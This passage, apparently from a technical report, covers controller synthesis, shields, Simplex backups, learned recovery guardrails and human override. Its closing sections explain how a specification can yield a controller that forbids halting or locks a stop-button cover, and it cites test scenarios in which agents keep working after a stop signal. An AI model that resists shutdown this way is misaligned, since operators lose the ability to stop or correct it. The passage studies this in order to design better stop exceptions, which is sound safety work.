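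The unknown quantities are the patient's future blood pressure and two cholesterol measures. The range of forecasts is wide; in year ten, for example, blood pressure can typically be about 44 mmHg above or below the central forecast.

The study measures losses in *quality-adjusted life-years*, where 1 is a year in full health. Its limit is 0.03, or about eleven days. If the right forecast is in the range, the expected loss compared with the best plan for that forecast stays within this limit, whichever treatments the doctor and patient choose from the plan.

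| Result | Share of the 32.0 million adults |
|---|---|
| plan offers several treatments in at least one health state and year | 93.6% |
| plan offers only one treatment throughout | 0.7% |
| no plan can meet the limit | 3.4% |
| unresolved | 2.2% |

In the median case, adults in the first group could choose from an average of 3.45 treatments. If they always chose the fewest drugs, they lost an average of 0.0030 quality-adjusted life-years, or about one day, under the central forecast. Adults with moderately high blood pressure but a low risk of heart attack and stroke had less choice, and 64% of them had several guaranteed options. Taking few drugs is better for them under some forecasts and intensive treatment is better under others, so it is hard to find a plan that suits both.

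Song and Marrero also built a plan for each patient from the central forecast alone, with the same limit. These plans stayed within the limit under every forecast for only 0.2% of adults. The plans did offer choices, but they guaranteed the limit only under the central forecast. The method adds treatments until no more fit within the limit, so a plan built for the central forecast has little room for error under any other. A plan also fails the test if even one permitted sequence of treatments exceeds the limit under any forecast.

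The failures were large, however. When Song and Marrero evaluated the rejected plans under 27 combinations of low, central and high values, the median of the largest losses was 0.30 quality-adjusted life-years, ten times the limit. These losses assume the worst choices and the worst forecasts, and they didn't estimate how likely those forecasts are. So the comparison shows that the guarantee depends on accounting for the uncertainty, but not how much health patients would lose on average if the uncertainty were ignored.

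The 93.6% likewise depends on what the study treats as uncertain. The study holds the drugs' effects fixed at their estimated values. In a sample of 244 patients chosen to cover a variety of cases, at least 234 had several guaranteed treatments under the standard range of forecasts. When Song and Marrero doubled that range, they could confirm this for only 155. The study consists entirely of calculations, so it doesn't show how doctors or patients would use such plans.

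### When the specification permits the wrong thing

All these guarantees apply only to the objective as written. Tang and colleagues used survival as the only reward in their sepsis study. In some states, the learned sets grouped very high doses of drugs and fluids with no treatment as nearly equivalent. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. But the two options differ in side effects and costs, which the reward leaves out.

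A strategy wins if it satisfies the written specification, whatever else people may want. By definition, the most permissive strategy allows everything that any winning strategy can do, including any behaviour that people would reject.

A most permissive controller is useful because it excludes only what the specification gives a reason to exclude. For the same reason, it always allows unwanted behaviour that the specification does not rule out, whereas an ordinary controller may avoid that behaviour by luck.

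Suppose a robot has six permitted actions at every step, and people would find one of them unacceptable. If it chooses at random, the probability that it takes the unacceptable action at least once in 20 steps is

$$1 - (5/6)^{20} \approx 97\%.$$

A controller that picked one of the six actions at random in advance and always repeated it would have only a 17% chance of ever taking the unacceptable one. If it did, it would take it at every step, so a single test would reveal the problem. This controller and the permissive one both take 3.3 unacceptable actions in 20 steps on average, but the permissive one takes at least one in nearly every run.

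Learned policies rarely choose at random, so the real figure may be much lower or higher than 97%. A policy that takes the unacceptable action once in 1,000 steps does so in only 2% of 20-step runs, so it has a 67% chance of getting through 20 test runs without taking it. But if the action earns slightly more reward than the other five, training will push the policy towards choosing that action whenever it can. The shield won't intervene because the specification permits the action. The travel agents that made up an urgent reason for business class also met a written condition in a way nobody wanted.

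Enlarging the allowed set therefore has a drawback, which the designer has to weigh against the benefit of more alternatives. This isn't a reason to remove the shield, because without one the policy could take the same unacceptable action and all the forbidden ones as well.

### How often written rules miss what people meant

How much this matters depends on how often specifications contain such gaps. Engineers increasingly use language models to write specifications, and recent studies have measured how often the results contain gaps of this kind.

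Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models and collected 450 formulas. The best model was right on 83% of single attempts. One of the hardest requirements was a rule about manual override, which the system must allow except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong answer had the form

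$$\Box\bigl((a \land \neg e \land \neg h) \to \bigcirc p\bigr),$$

which means that if automatic control is active ($a$) and neither special condition ($e$ or $h$) holds, the system must permit override ($p$) at the next step. This looks right, but it places no restriction on the system when one of the special conditions does hold. A most permissive strategy for this formula would therefore allow override in exactly the cases that the requirement prohibits. Across the study, 23 formulas could come out true even though the system violated the requirement, and 32 left out part of the requirement.

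Other errors involve timing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tested requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a case where the model read "unless" as "not" when it meant "until a certain condition occurs". In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), models also succeeded less often as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested.

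A specification can also copy the faults of the system it is supposed to check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs written by people for programming contests, each with its written requirement, without mentioning the faults. The models had to write a specification that each faulty program would fail if the specification was good. A verifier then checked each program against its specification.

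| Model | Matched the requirement and exposed the fault | Let the faulty program pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24.3% | 7.6% |

In the remaining cases, the specification contained syntax errors, failed the program for the wrong reason or was too complex to classify. The last column is the most relevant here because it counts specifications that accept unwanted behaviour. In 60% of these cases, the specification described what the faulty program did, rather than merely being too weak. Engineers who derive rules from logs of an existing controller run the same risk.

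These figures don't directly give the error rate for a deployed shield. Wang and colleagues studied specifications for small C programs and switched off the models' extended reasoning, and Newcomb and Ochoa chose only 15 requirements. But both studies found errors in the specifications themselves, which checking a controller against its specification can't detect.

### Possible remedies

A stricter specification helps if someone knows where the gap is. The override formula needs only one more rule, forbidding override whenever either special condition holds. If nobody knows where the gap is, extra rules may remove the wrong actions. Suppose a new rule removes two of the five good actions and leaves the unacceptable one. If the robot chooses at random among the remaining four at each step, the probability that it takes the unacceptable action within 20 steps rises from 97% to 99.7%. The robot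 also has fewer alternatives when something breaks, and with enough extra rules it may have no winning strategy.

The strictest approach is to allow only actions that a person has reviewed. A person can easily review six actions if whether each is acceptable doesn't depend on when the robot takes it, but can't review every text that a language-model agent could write.

Designers can also write several specifications and allow an action only if all of them permit it. If three specifications each have a 20% chance of permitting the unacceptable action, and their errors are independent, all three permit it with a probability of only 0.8%. However, this also rules out more good actions. If each specification wrongly blocks 10% of them, about 73% remain. The designer also has to solve the game again for the combined specification, because intersecting the allowed sets can leave the robot with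 no allowed action, for example when one specification allows only waiting and another allows only going to B.

This works much worse when a requirement is hard to formalise. For the override rule, four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested failed on all five attempts. Three formulas that each had an 83% chance of missing the ban would all miss it 57% of the time if their errors were independent. The models often made the same mistake, so the true figure could be higher.

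Comparing several specifications of the same requirement can still give a useful warning that it is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system in which a language model formalises a requirement several times and a solver checks whether the versions are equivalent. If they keep differing, the requirement is probably ambiguous and someone should clarify it. The method can't detect an error that all the versions share.

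Asking people to clarify requirements improves accuracy. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one translation system got 44.4% of formulas right on its own and 86.1% right when people could correct its interpretation, which still left about one in seven wrong. The survey also notes that researchers measure this accuracy against known correct answers, which don't exist when engineers write rules for a new domain.

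The remaining option is to let a person choose the action, as Milani Fard and Pineau proposed. The person can reject an action for reasons that appear nowhere in the specification, so this is the only remedy that doesn't require anyone to foresee the gap. But the person has to recognise the unacceptable action every time. Suppose the robot proposes one of the six actions at random at each step, and the person catches the unacceptable one 90% of the time. The chance that it gets through at least once in 20 steps is 29%, or 3% if the person catches it 99% of the time. We would need experiments to find out how reliably people choose from such menus.

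A computed guarantee and a person can each limit errors that the other can't. In the blood pressure study, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, even if the patient and the doctor choose badly from the plan every year. If the model leaves out a drawback of a treatment, only the patient or the doctor can notice it.

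## Does an open action amount to a usable fallback?

Suppose the robot at loading bay A is supposed to go to corridor B, but the door sticks. Waiting at A is an allowed action, but it is a usable fallback only if the parking brake works at that moment, some controller can apply it, and there is enough time for it to stop the robot before the robot reaches the door. The robot must also be able to handle whatever happens next at A.

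A most permissive strategy guarantees only that waiting cannot lead to a collision if the robot manages to wait and then keeps choosing allowed actions. It doesn't guarantee that a second action will be allowed.

### Asking for two actions everywhere

In the five-state game, B has only one allowed action, which is to return to A. An engineer who wants a spare action in every state could make the removal procedure stricter, so that it keeps a controller state only if at least two of its moves stay in $W$:

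1. Remove C and E, as before. $W$ is now {A, B}.
2. B has only one move that stays in $W$. Remove B.
3. A can now only wait. Remove A.
4. $W$ is empty.

So no strategy can keep the robot away from X and also offer it two actions at every step. Adding a parking bay to the corridor would help more than a better algorithm, because A and B would then each have two moves and the procedure would keep both.

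A single action is enough, however, if it can always get the robot back from B. If every suitable move from a state can fail, Anand and colleagues suggest extra maintenance or protective hardware for the robot's actuators.

Another approach is to count how many faults the controller can tolerate from each state. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) adds *disturbances* to the game, which are rare events that replace the controller's move with a different one. Suppose the robot occasionally slips from B onto the ramp at C. One slip is enough to cause a collision, so the robot can tolerate none at B. At A, it can wait forever without risking a slip. Both states are in the winning region, and the most permissive strategy treats them alike, but the most resilient strategy stays at A.

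In safety games, the most permissive strategy contains every safe way to avoid a harmful disturbance, so a controller can use it to find those moves. With a liveness objective, the controller may have to risk the disturbance. In the patrol game, for example, the robot has to keep visiting B and could slip on any visit. Computing the most resilient strategy adds only a polynomial amount of time to solving the original game.

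Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to MDPs in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*. They look for the fewest disturbances that push the probability of success below the required level. In one example, an opponent must be able to disturb the system twice in a single run, but needs only 1.1 disturbances per run on average. They warn that the average can hide rare cases in which very few disturbances are enough.

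### Temporary, permanent and shared faults

After a temporary fault, the fallback only has to last until the missing action is available again. If the door sticks for ten minutes, the robot can wait. A permanent fault removes the action from every later step, so the outcome depends on where the robot is when the fault occurs.

| Move lost for good | Robot is at A | Robot is at B |
|---|---|---|
| waiting at A | moves back and forth between A and B | returns to A, then moves back and forth |
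| A to B | waits | returns to A, then waits |
| B to A | waits and must never enter B again | has no allowed action |

The robot gets stuck in only one of the six cases. But if the way back from B fails while the robot is at A, it has to detect the failure before it next enters the corridor.

*Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which an opponent permanently deletes one edge of the graph every turn. In one version, the other player tries to make as many moves as possible before getting stuck. If an opponent deleted the moves between A and B in this way, the robot could make two moves if it waited first, and one if it went straight to B.

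Some faults remove several actions at once. A broken drive motor stops the robot from going either way between A and B, and a computer crash may leave it unable to do anything. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each of two actions fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each action's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often.

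Candidate actions can also fail together because one learned policy generated them all. If a language-model agent has misunderstood its task, its second and third proposals will probably be based on the same misunderstanding. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to one question varied randomly around the model's average. Averaging many answers removes this variation, but not the difference between the model's average and the truth.

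Switching to another model helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In the same study, the average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more when both models are accurate, so two strong models may be poor backups for each other.

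A system can also have a good alternative available but be unable to identify it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

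These studies tested answers to questions rather than actions, so their figures don't carry over directly to agents. But the results make it risky to assume that several proposals will fail independently, even if they come from different models.

### A separate backup controller

The main alternative to choosing another action from the allowed set is to switch to a different controller. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) present the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They developed it to let factories upgrade their software without stopping production. They point out that running the same program on several computers doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy contains the same error.

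One proposal is to use two systems that may behave differently as long as both meet the essential requirements. Its everyday example is the oxygen mask in an aircraft, which is generally no substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

A Simplex system has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs. One is fast but unverified, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but proven correct. A small verified component prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items and checks whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct, however bad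 the fast program is.

A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because the correct command may be unknown. Sha therefore checks only whether the backup could still recover after the command. The Boeing 777 applies this principle. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

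The backup's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe, and it is never larger than the winning region. In the five-state game, a backup that returns to A and then waits can recover from both A and B, so the main controller loses no allowed actions. A backup that can only park can recover only from A, so the monitor has to keep the robot out of B. In return, a specific controller can take over after every action the monitor allows.

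#### How the switch works

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a neural network that balances a rod on a rotating arm. The state $x$ consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers computed a matrix $P$ such that, according to their model, the backup can recover from every state with

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1.$$

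The monitor computes the left-hand side every two milliseconds. If the value reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup, and it switches back only when the value falls below 0.1. This gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

Speed matters because the rod falls quickly. The control loop runs every 4 milliseconds, and the neural network's outputs took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive. The monitor also switches to the backup if an output is late. Computing the value took less than half a microsecond.

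Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because a single bad command could move the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this out to save time, since their estimated region was much smaller than the true one. The omission caused no failures in their experiments, but it weakens the guarantee.

#### What the backup costs

Someone has to build and verify the second controller and protect it from the first. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and its backup in separate virtual machines, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network wouldn't reach the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it offers no guarantee if the backup or the monitor fails.

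A simple backup may also keep the system from finishing its task. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a learned driving model in a simulator. The researchers made the model miss a parked obstacle, either in the car's own lane or in the next one. One backup could only stop the car. The other also used the learned model's lane detection, and for obstacles in the next lane it only eased off the accelerator. The table shows the results of ten runs in each setting.

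| Controller | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| learned model alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
| with stop-only backup | 10 safe stops | 1 route completed |
| with lane information | 10 safe stops | 7 routes completed |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit anything, so the stop-only backup made the car no safer and kept it from finishing nine routes. In a separate test, the backup gave a planner the obstacle's location and let it try again before the car had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its own lane.

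If a backup uses learned outputs, the same error can cause both the backup and the component it guards to fail. Bansal and colleagues prove that, to avoid this, the backup must not use any output that the component also depends on. They let the backup use lane detection because it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it.

However, this rule allows a shared data source. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensors, so a sensor fault could affect both. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, since Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors, brakes and lane detection all work. They also assume that obstacles don't move.

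A language-model agent could have a backup of this kind if someone could define a safe way to stop. The travel agent's backup might cancel every booking and pass the request to a person. Its recoverable region would contain the states in which every booking is still refundable. Before finding a flight, the agent could book a refundable hotel but not a non-refundable one. This region shrinks over time, because free cancellation periods run out even if the agent does nothing. The backup would also fail if the website that took the booking were down when the agent needed to cancel.

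### When refusing to act causes harm

Most guardrails for language models have no backup beyond refusing to produce an output. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that relying on refusal can be dangerous when the world keeps changing. In their driving simulation, a language model steers a car that has a turning radius of 12 metres and moves at a constant 10 metres per second. The model makes a decision every half second, or every 5 metres.

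Suppose this car is heading straight for a wall 15 metres away. If it turns now, it misses the wall by 3 metres. If a guardrail blocks the model's command and the car goes straight for one more step, it is 10 metres from the wall and can no longer avoid it, even if a person takes over at that point.

Pandya and colleagues therefore train a guardrail called ReGuard that both detects danger and chooses a recovery action. It is a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, which they fine-tuned by trial and error in a simulator. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to the nearest failure in state $s$, with negative values for failures. ReGuard learns an approximate solution of

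$$Q(z,a) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $z$ is the model's internal representation of the situation, $a$ the proposed action, and $s'$ and $z'$ the state and representation that follow. $Q(z,a)$ is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes action $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. To make learning stable, the training uses a version that gives slightly less weight to the distant future.

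The monitor and the recovery policy both come from this function. ReGuard allows the proposed action if $Q(z,a)$ is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$. The thresholded scores for robots and mazes work similarly, but here the input is a written description and the action is text. In the driving tasks, the function also accounts for whether the car can reach its goal.

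#### Driving

In the first experiment, each recovery policy drove the car the whole time.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| trained with the exact physical state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| trained to copy that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
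| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard performed fairly close to the policy that received the exact state. GPT-4o and GPT-5 date from 2024 and 2025 and were not specially trained for this task, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to shield three other language models, without retraining it for each. They compared it with a monitor based on LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, which they trained to recognise actions that lead to an immediate crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, whereas a real car would have kept moving. With the monitor, the share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest share for all three models.

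Adding a recovery policy to the LlamaGuard monitor barely helped, even when the policy was the one that copied the exact-state policy's choices, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The monitor's alarms came too late for that policy. In the example with the wall, a monitor that looks one step ahead would raise no alarm at 10 metres, because the next 5 metres are clear, but would raise one at 5 metres, when no policy could help. A good monitor and a good recovery policy can therefore fail together if the alarm comes after the last point from which the policy can recover.

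#### Shopping and advice to drivers

In the shopping experiment, an agent must bring the total in an online cart below \$50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds five items at \$30 and three at \$15. Removing the five \$30 items leaves \$45. If the agent removes a \$15 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is \$60, so it can no longer complete the task even though it has four removals left.

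ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o without extra training. ReGuard's small base model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence, but the results suggest that a capable general model may already be able to recover in familiar situations.

In the third experiment, ReGuard could only give written advice to a driver played by another language model. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did the opposite.

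| Driver | Reached the goal, alone → with ReGuard | Failed, alone → with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no special instructions | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| follows only urgent advice | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard learned to adapt its wording, for example by stressing the danger and writing the recommended action in capitals for the driver who needed urgency. But its prompt already contained the correct steering action, so this experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver, not to find the right action. The driver who needed urgency still failed in more than half of the runs.

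#### When both the monitor and the fallback are learned

ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. In the driving task, the monitor accepted 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy succeeded, but also 44% of those from which the policy failed. In the latter cases, no alarm triggered the recovery policy, which would have been too weak anyway.

This is a common-cause failure, because the monitor and the recovery policy use the same estimates. If the network overrates a turn, the policy may choose that turn as the recovery, and the monitor may classify the car as safe because the turn is available. Taking the maximum over actions makes this more likely because it favours overrated actions. A Simplex monitor for the same car would rely on a region that engineers had worked out for a known manoeuvre, so its errors would be unrelated to the learned policy's.

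Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. They suggest testing the finished controller statistically, which could put an upper bound on its failure rate in situations like those in the test. Their method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents lack, and each guardrail works for only one fixed specification. Training took 66 hours on one GPU for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

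A learned recovery policy is most useful where nobody can write a verified backup. Engineers could combine the two by letting the learned policy handle most dangers and a verified controller override it. The learned policy could steer around an obstacle, and the verified controller would brake if the car came too close. But the simulated car can't brake, so its backup would need a turn that works from every position the monitor allows.

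## Can a person use the open actions to override the system?

An override, unlike a fallback, begins with a person. Suppose the robot at loading bay A is about to go to corridor B. The operator could do one of three things:

- choose within the allowed set, by making the robot wait because a cleaner is in the corridor
- choose outside it, by sending the robot through crossing E because the road is closed to traffic today
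- stop the system, by ending the robot's work altogether.

The allowed set offers waiting directly. It excludes the crossing, and if the robot has a liveness objective, it may exclude stopping too.

### Choosing from a menu

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people choose when an AI limits their options. The 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, and burning tiles can set fire to their neighbours. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to put out. The final score is the number of tiles that never burned.

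A neural network trained on the game scored each burning tile, and the software rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst 0. The player could choose only tiles that scored at least $1 - \varepsilon$, plus a few others that a small random bonus raised above the threshold. Ignoring the bonus, if four tiles score 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, the player can choose from two tiles when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and all four when $\varepsilon = 1$.

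With $\varepsilon$ at 0, the player almost always has to take the tile the AI ranks highest, so the result is close to the AI's. Players who could choose any tile did much worse than the AI. Players did best with $\varepsilon$ between about 0.08 and 0.12, where their average reward was 2.31% higher than the AI's and 29.65% higher than that of players who could choose any tile.

The large gain came from limiting the players' choices. The small gain, 2.31%, matters more for override because it shows that players improved the result on average when they departed from the AI's favourite action. The reward counts the tiles that catch fire, so on a map of 100 tiles this gain saves about two tiles per game at most. The game also had no action that the AI rated highly but people would find unacceptable, so it doesn't show how often people would catch one.

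The menus also come with no guarantee, unlike near-optimal sets that limit the total loss. Suppose three tiles would lead to losses of 10, 14 and 60 tiles. Their rescaled scores are 1, 0.92 and 0, so a menu with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ includes a choice that loses four more tiles than the best one. If the losses were 10, 10.1 and 10.2, the menu would contain only one tile, even though the choice would hardly matter.

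Designers can find the best width by experiment. Straitouri and colleagues developed a search method that tries several values of $\varepsilon$ and concentrates on the promising ones. In one demonstration using data from the study, the search was allowed up to 30,000 games, almost twice as many as the participants had played. Few organisations could run that many trials of a real task. The method also uses the same $\varepsilon$ in every situation, although people may need more choice in some than in others.

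### Menus for doctors

A doctor using the sepsis menus of Tang and colleagues can consider factors that the survival reward omits, such as the patient's preference for a less invasive treatment or the equipment available. The task has 25 possible dose combinations every four hours, few enough to display on one screen.

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, offer several treatments for a different reason, which is that the data may not show which one is best. One of their methods computes a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome and finds the interval with the highest lower end. It then keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches that value. Here is an example with invented recovery rates:

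| Treatment | Interval with little data | Interval with more data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60–80% | 69–71% |
| B | 55–75% | 64–66% |
| C | 30–50% | 39–41% |
| On the menu | A, B | A |

These menus grow when the data are uncertain, whereas the guaranteed treatment plans for high blood pressure shrink. The guarantees also differ. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the menu includes at least one of the best treatments, but others on it may be worse. A doctor who sees five treatments therefore needs to know whether all five are acceptable or the software can't tell them apart.

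The value of such a menu also depends on who chooses from it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied their methods to data on trauma care and in-vitro fertilisation. They did not observe doctors using their menus, so they replaced the doctor with simple rules: pick at random, follow past prescribing habits or take the lowest dose. If two treatments have recovery rates of 80% and 60%, picking at random gives an average of 70%. If doctors used to prescribe the better one three times out of four, following their habits gives 75%. The random rule gives a lower limit on the menu's real value only if doctors choose better than chance.

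### Menus of text or code

A person can choose a tile or a dose by glancing at a short list. Reading five versions of a 2,000-word contract from a language-model agent takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, and the versions may differ in only one clause. In a computer program, the harmful part may be a single line whose effect depends on which files are present when the program runs.

Straitouri and colleagues' method needs a score for every action on a finite list. They suggest that a language model could supply these scores, which would work for a menu of tool names. A menu of complete texts or programs could only contain a sample of the possible ones, and if one model wrote them all, they may share the same mistake. The fire game and the clinical studies do not measure how well people choose from menus like these.

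### When the operator wants a forbidden action

An operator who knows that the road at E is closed has a good reason to send the robot across. But the game graph still contains the move from E to a collision, so a shield that treats the operator's commands like the policy's will replace this command with another action.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that even a robot that perfectly understands a person's goals may choose something disastrous if it lacks a fact that the person has. But the person should not always prevail. In their example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

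Designers can settle who prevails in several ways:

| Rule | If the operator is right | If the operator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shield always prevails | the robot misses a safe crossing | the shield prevents a possible collision |
| The operator always prevails | the robot crosses | the robot may be hit |
| A second person must agree | the robot crosses after a delay | the second person may notice the mistake |
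| The operator corrects the model and the shield recomputes | the robot crosses | the robot may be hit, but all other rules still hold |

How reliable the operator must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as a crossing does good. If every mistaken order ended in a collision, the operator would have to be right 99.9% of the time for the orders to do more good than harm. If only one in 100 did, about 90% would be enough.

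Correcting the model keeps more of the guarantee than switching off the shield. If the operator reports that the road is closed, the software can delete the move from E to X and solve the game again. The winning region is then {A, B, E}, so the robot may cross, and the shield still keeps it off the ramp at C. The correction has to expire when the road reopens, or the shield will still allow the crossing after traffic returns.

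This works only for facts that the model can express. An operator who rejects a rule itself has to change the specification, and an organisation may want to decide in advance who can change which rules. For instance, a manager might be allowed to waive the travel manual's limit on business class, but not a limit that protects other people on the road.

If the operator overrides the system, the robot has no guarantee while it is at E. If it gets back to A, the guarantee resumes, because the strategy for avoiding X depends only on the current state. A shield with a risk allowance would also have to subtract the risk of the crossing from the remaining allowance.

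### Why a shield may refuse to stop

If the robot only has to avoid collisions, it may stop wherever a stationary robot is safe. A liveness objective can rule out stopping altogether. Take the patrol game, in which the robot has to visit B again and again:

1. Add a state called "halted", which the robot never leaves.
2. A play that enters this state visits B only finitely often, so it loses.
3. A winning strategy allows no losing plays. So every winning strategy forbids halting, from every state and at any time.

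Waiting is different, because the patrol template allows the robot to wait at A for any finite time. The operator could keep the robot there for an hour but couldn't tell it to stop for good.

If the objective is to do something once, the ban lasts until the task is complete. In MENTOR, Anand and colleagues call an unfinished task an *open duty*, and the shield blocks the agent's closing call while one remains. Suppose the traveller cancels the trip after the distance check and tells the agent to stop. If the agent then tries to make the closing call, the shield blocks it and recommends booking a flight, because its record still contains the original request. The traveller could shut down the program from outside, since the shield checks only the agent's own calls, but that would leave any half-finished task incomplete.

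Including the stop button in the game makes the model more faithful, but it can also produce a strategy that disables the button, even without any learning. Suppose the operator can halt the robot at A, and the robot can lock the button's cover. The algorithm treats the operator as part of the environment, and therefore as an opponent who might press the button before the next patrol. The robot can then guarantee its patrols only by locking the cover first.

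### Writing the stop as an exception

To avoid this, the specification has to release the robot from its duty when someone asks it to stop. Let $h$ mean that the operator has requested a stop. Three formulas are enough for the patrol:

- $\Box(h \to \bigcirc\Box\,\text{halted})$: after a request, the robot halts at the next step and stays halted.
- $\Box\Diamond B \lor \Diamond h$: the robot keeps visiting B unless the operator requests a stop.
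- $\Box\,\neg\text{lock}$: the robot never locks the cover.

The exception must refer to the request. If the second formula contained $\Diamond\,\text{halted}$ instead of $\Diamond h$, the robot could satisfy it by halting immediately without a request.

Engineers also have to keep the operator as an opponent in the model. Suppose they instead assume that the operator presses the button with 1% probability at each step. A request then eventually comes with probability one, so a robot can satisfy the second formula with probability one by waiting at A forever, without patrolling.

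A pause needs a different exception. Under $\Diamond h$, a ten-minute pause would permanently release the robot from its patrols. The formula $\Box\Diamond B \lor \Diamond\Box\,\text{held}$ releases it only if the pause never ends. But an opponent could then pause the robot every time it reached the corridor door, so the designer also has to assume that the operator leaves enough time between pauses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends procedures for safely resuming work when an interruption turns out to have been unnecessary.

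For the travel agent, the duty could be that a booking eventually succeeds or the traveller cancels. The shield would then need a cancellation record that the agent can't write to.

### Where it is safe to stop

The first formula requires the robot to halt within one step, wherever it is. In the loading-bay game, the robot can stand still at A, but the graph has no waiting move at B. If the robot must always be able to halt on the spot, it can never enter the corridor, and the patrol becomes impossible. If it is allowed one move first, it can return from B to A and halt there.

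In general, an engineer can work backwards from the states where a stationary system is safe:

1. Let $S_0$ be the set of states in which the system can stay halted without a violation, whatever the environment does.
2. To get $S_{i+1}$, add to $S_i$ every controller state with a move into $S_i$ and every environment state whose moves all lead into $S_i$.
3. To guarantee a stop within $k$ moves, keep the system inside $S_k$ at all times.

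| Moves allowed before halting | Where the robot may go | Can it patrol? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | no |
| 1 | A, B | yes |

If the operator wants to be able to stop the robot immediately, the robot therefore has fewer permitted actions before anyone presses the button. $S_k$ is also the recoverable region of a backup controller whose only function is to stop the system in time.

For a software agent, a safe stopping point depends on what the agent has already started. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes a family of scenarios called *interruption failure*, in which an agent receives a clear signal to stop or pause but still carries out queued operations, publishes results or resumes without permission. The scenarios include automating laboratory work and dispensing medication. The work is often nearly finished, so completing it looks attractive.

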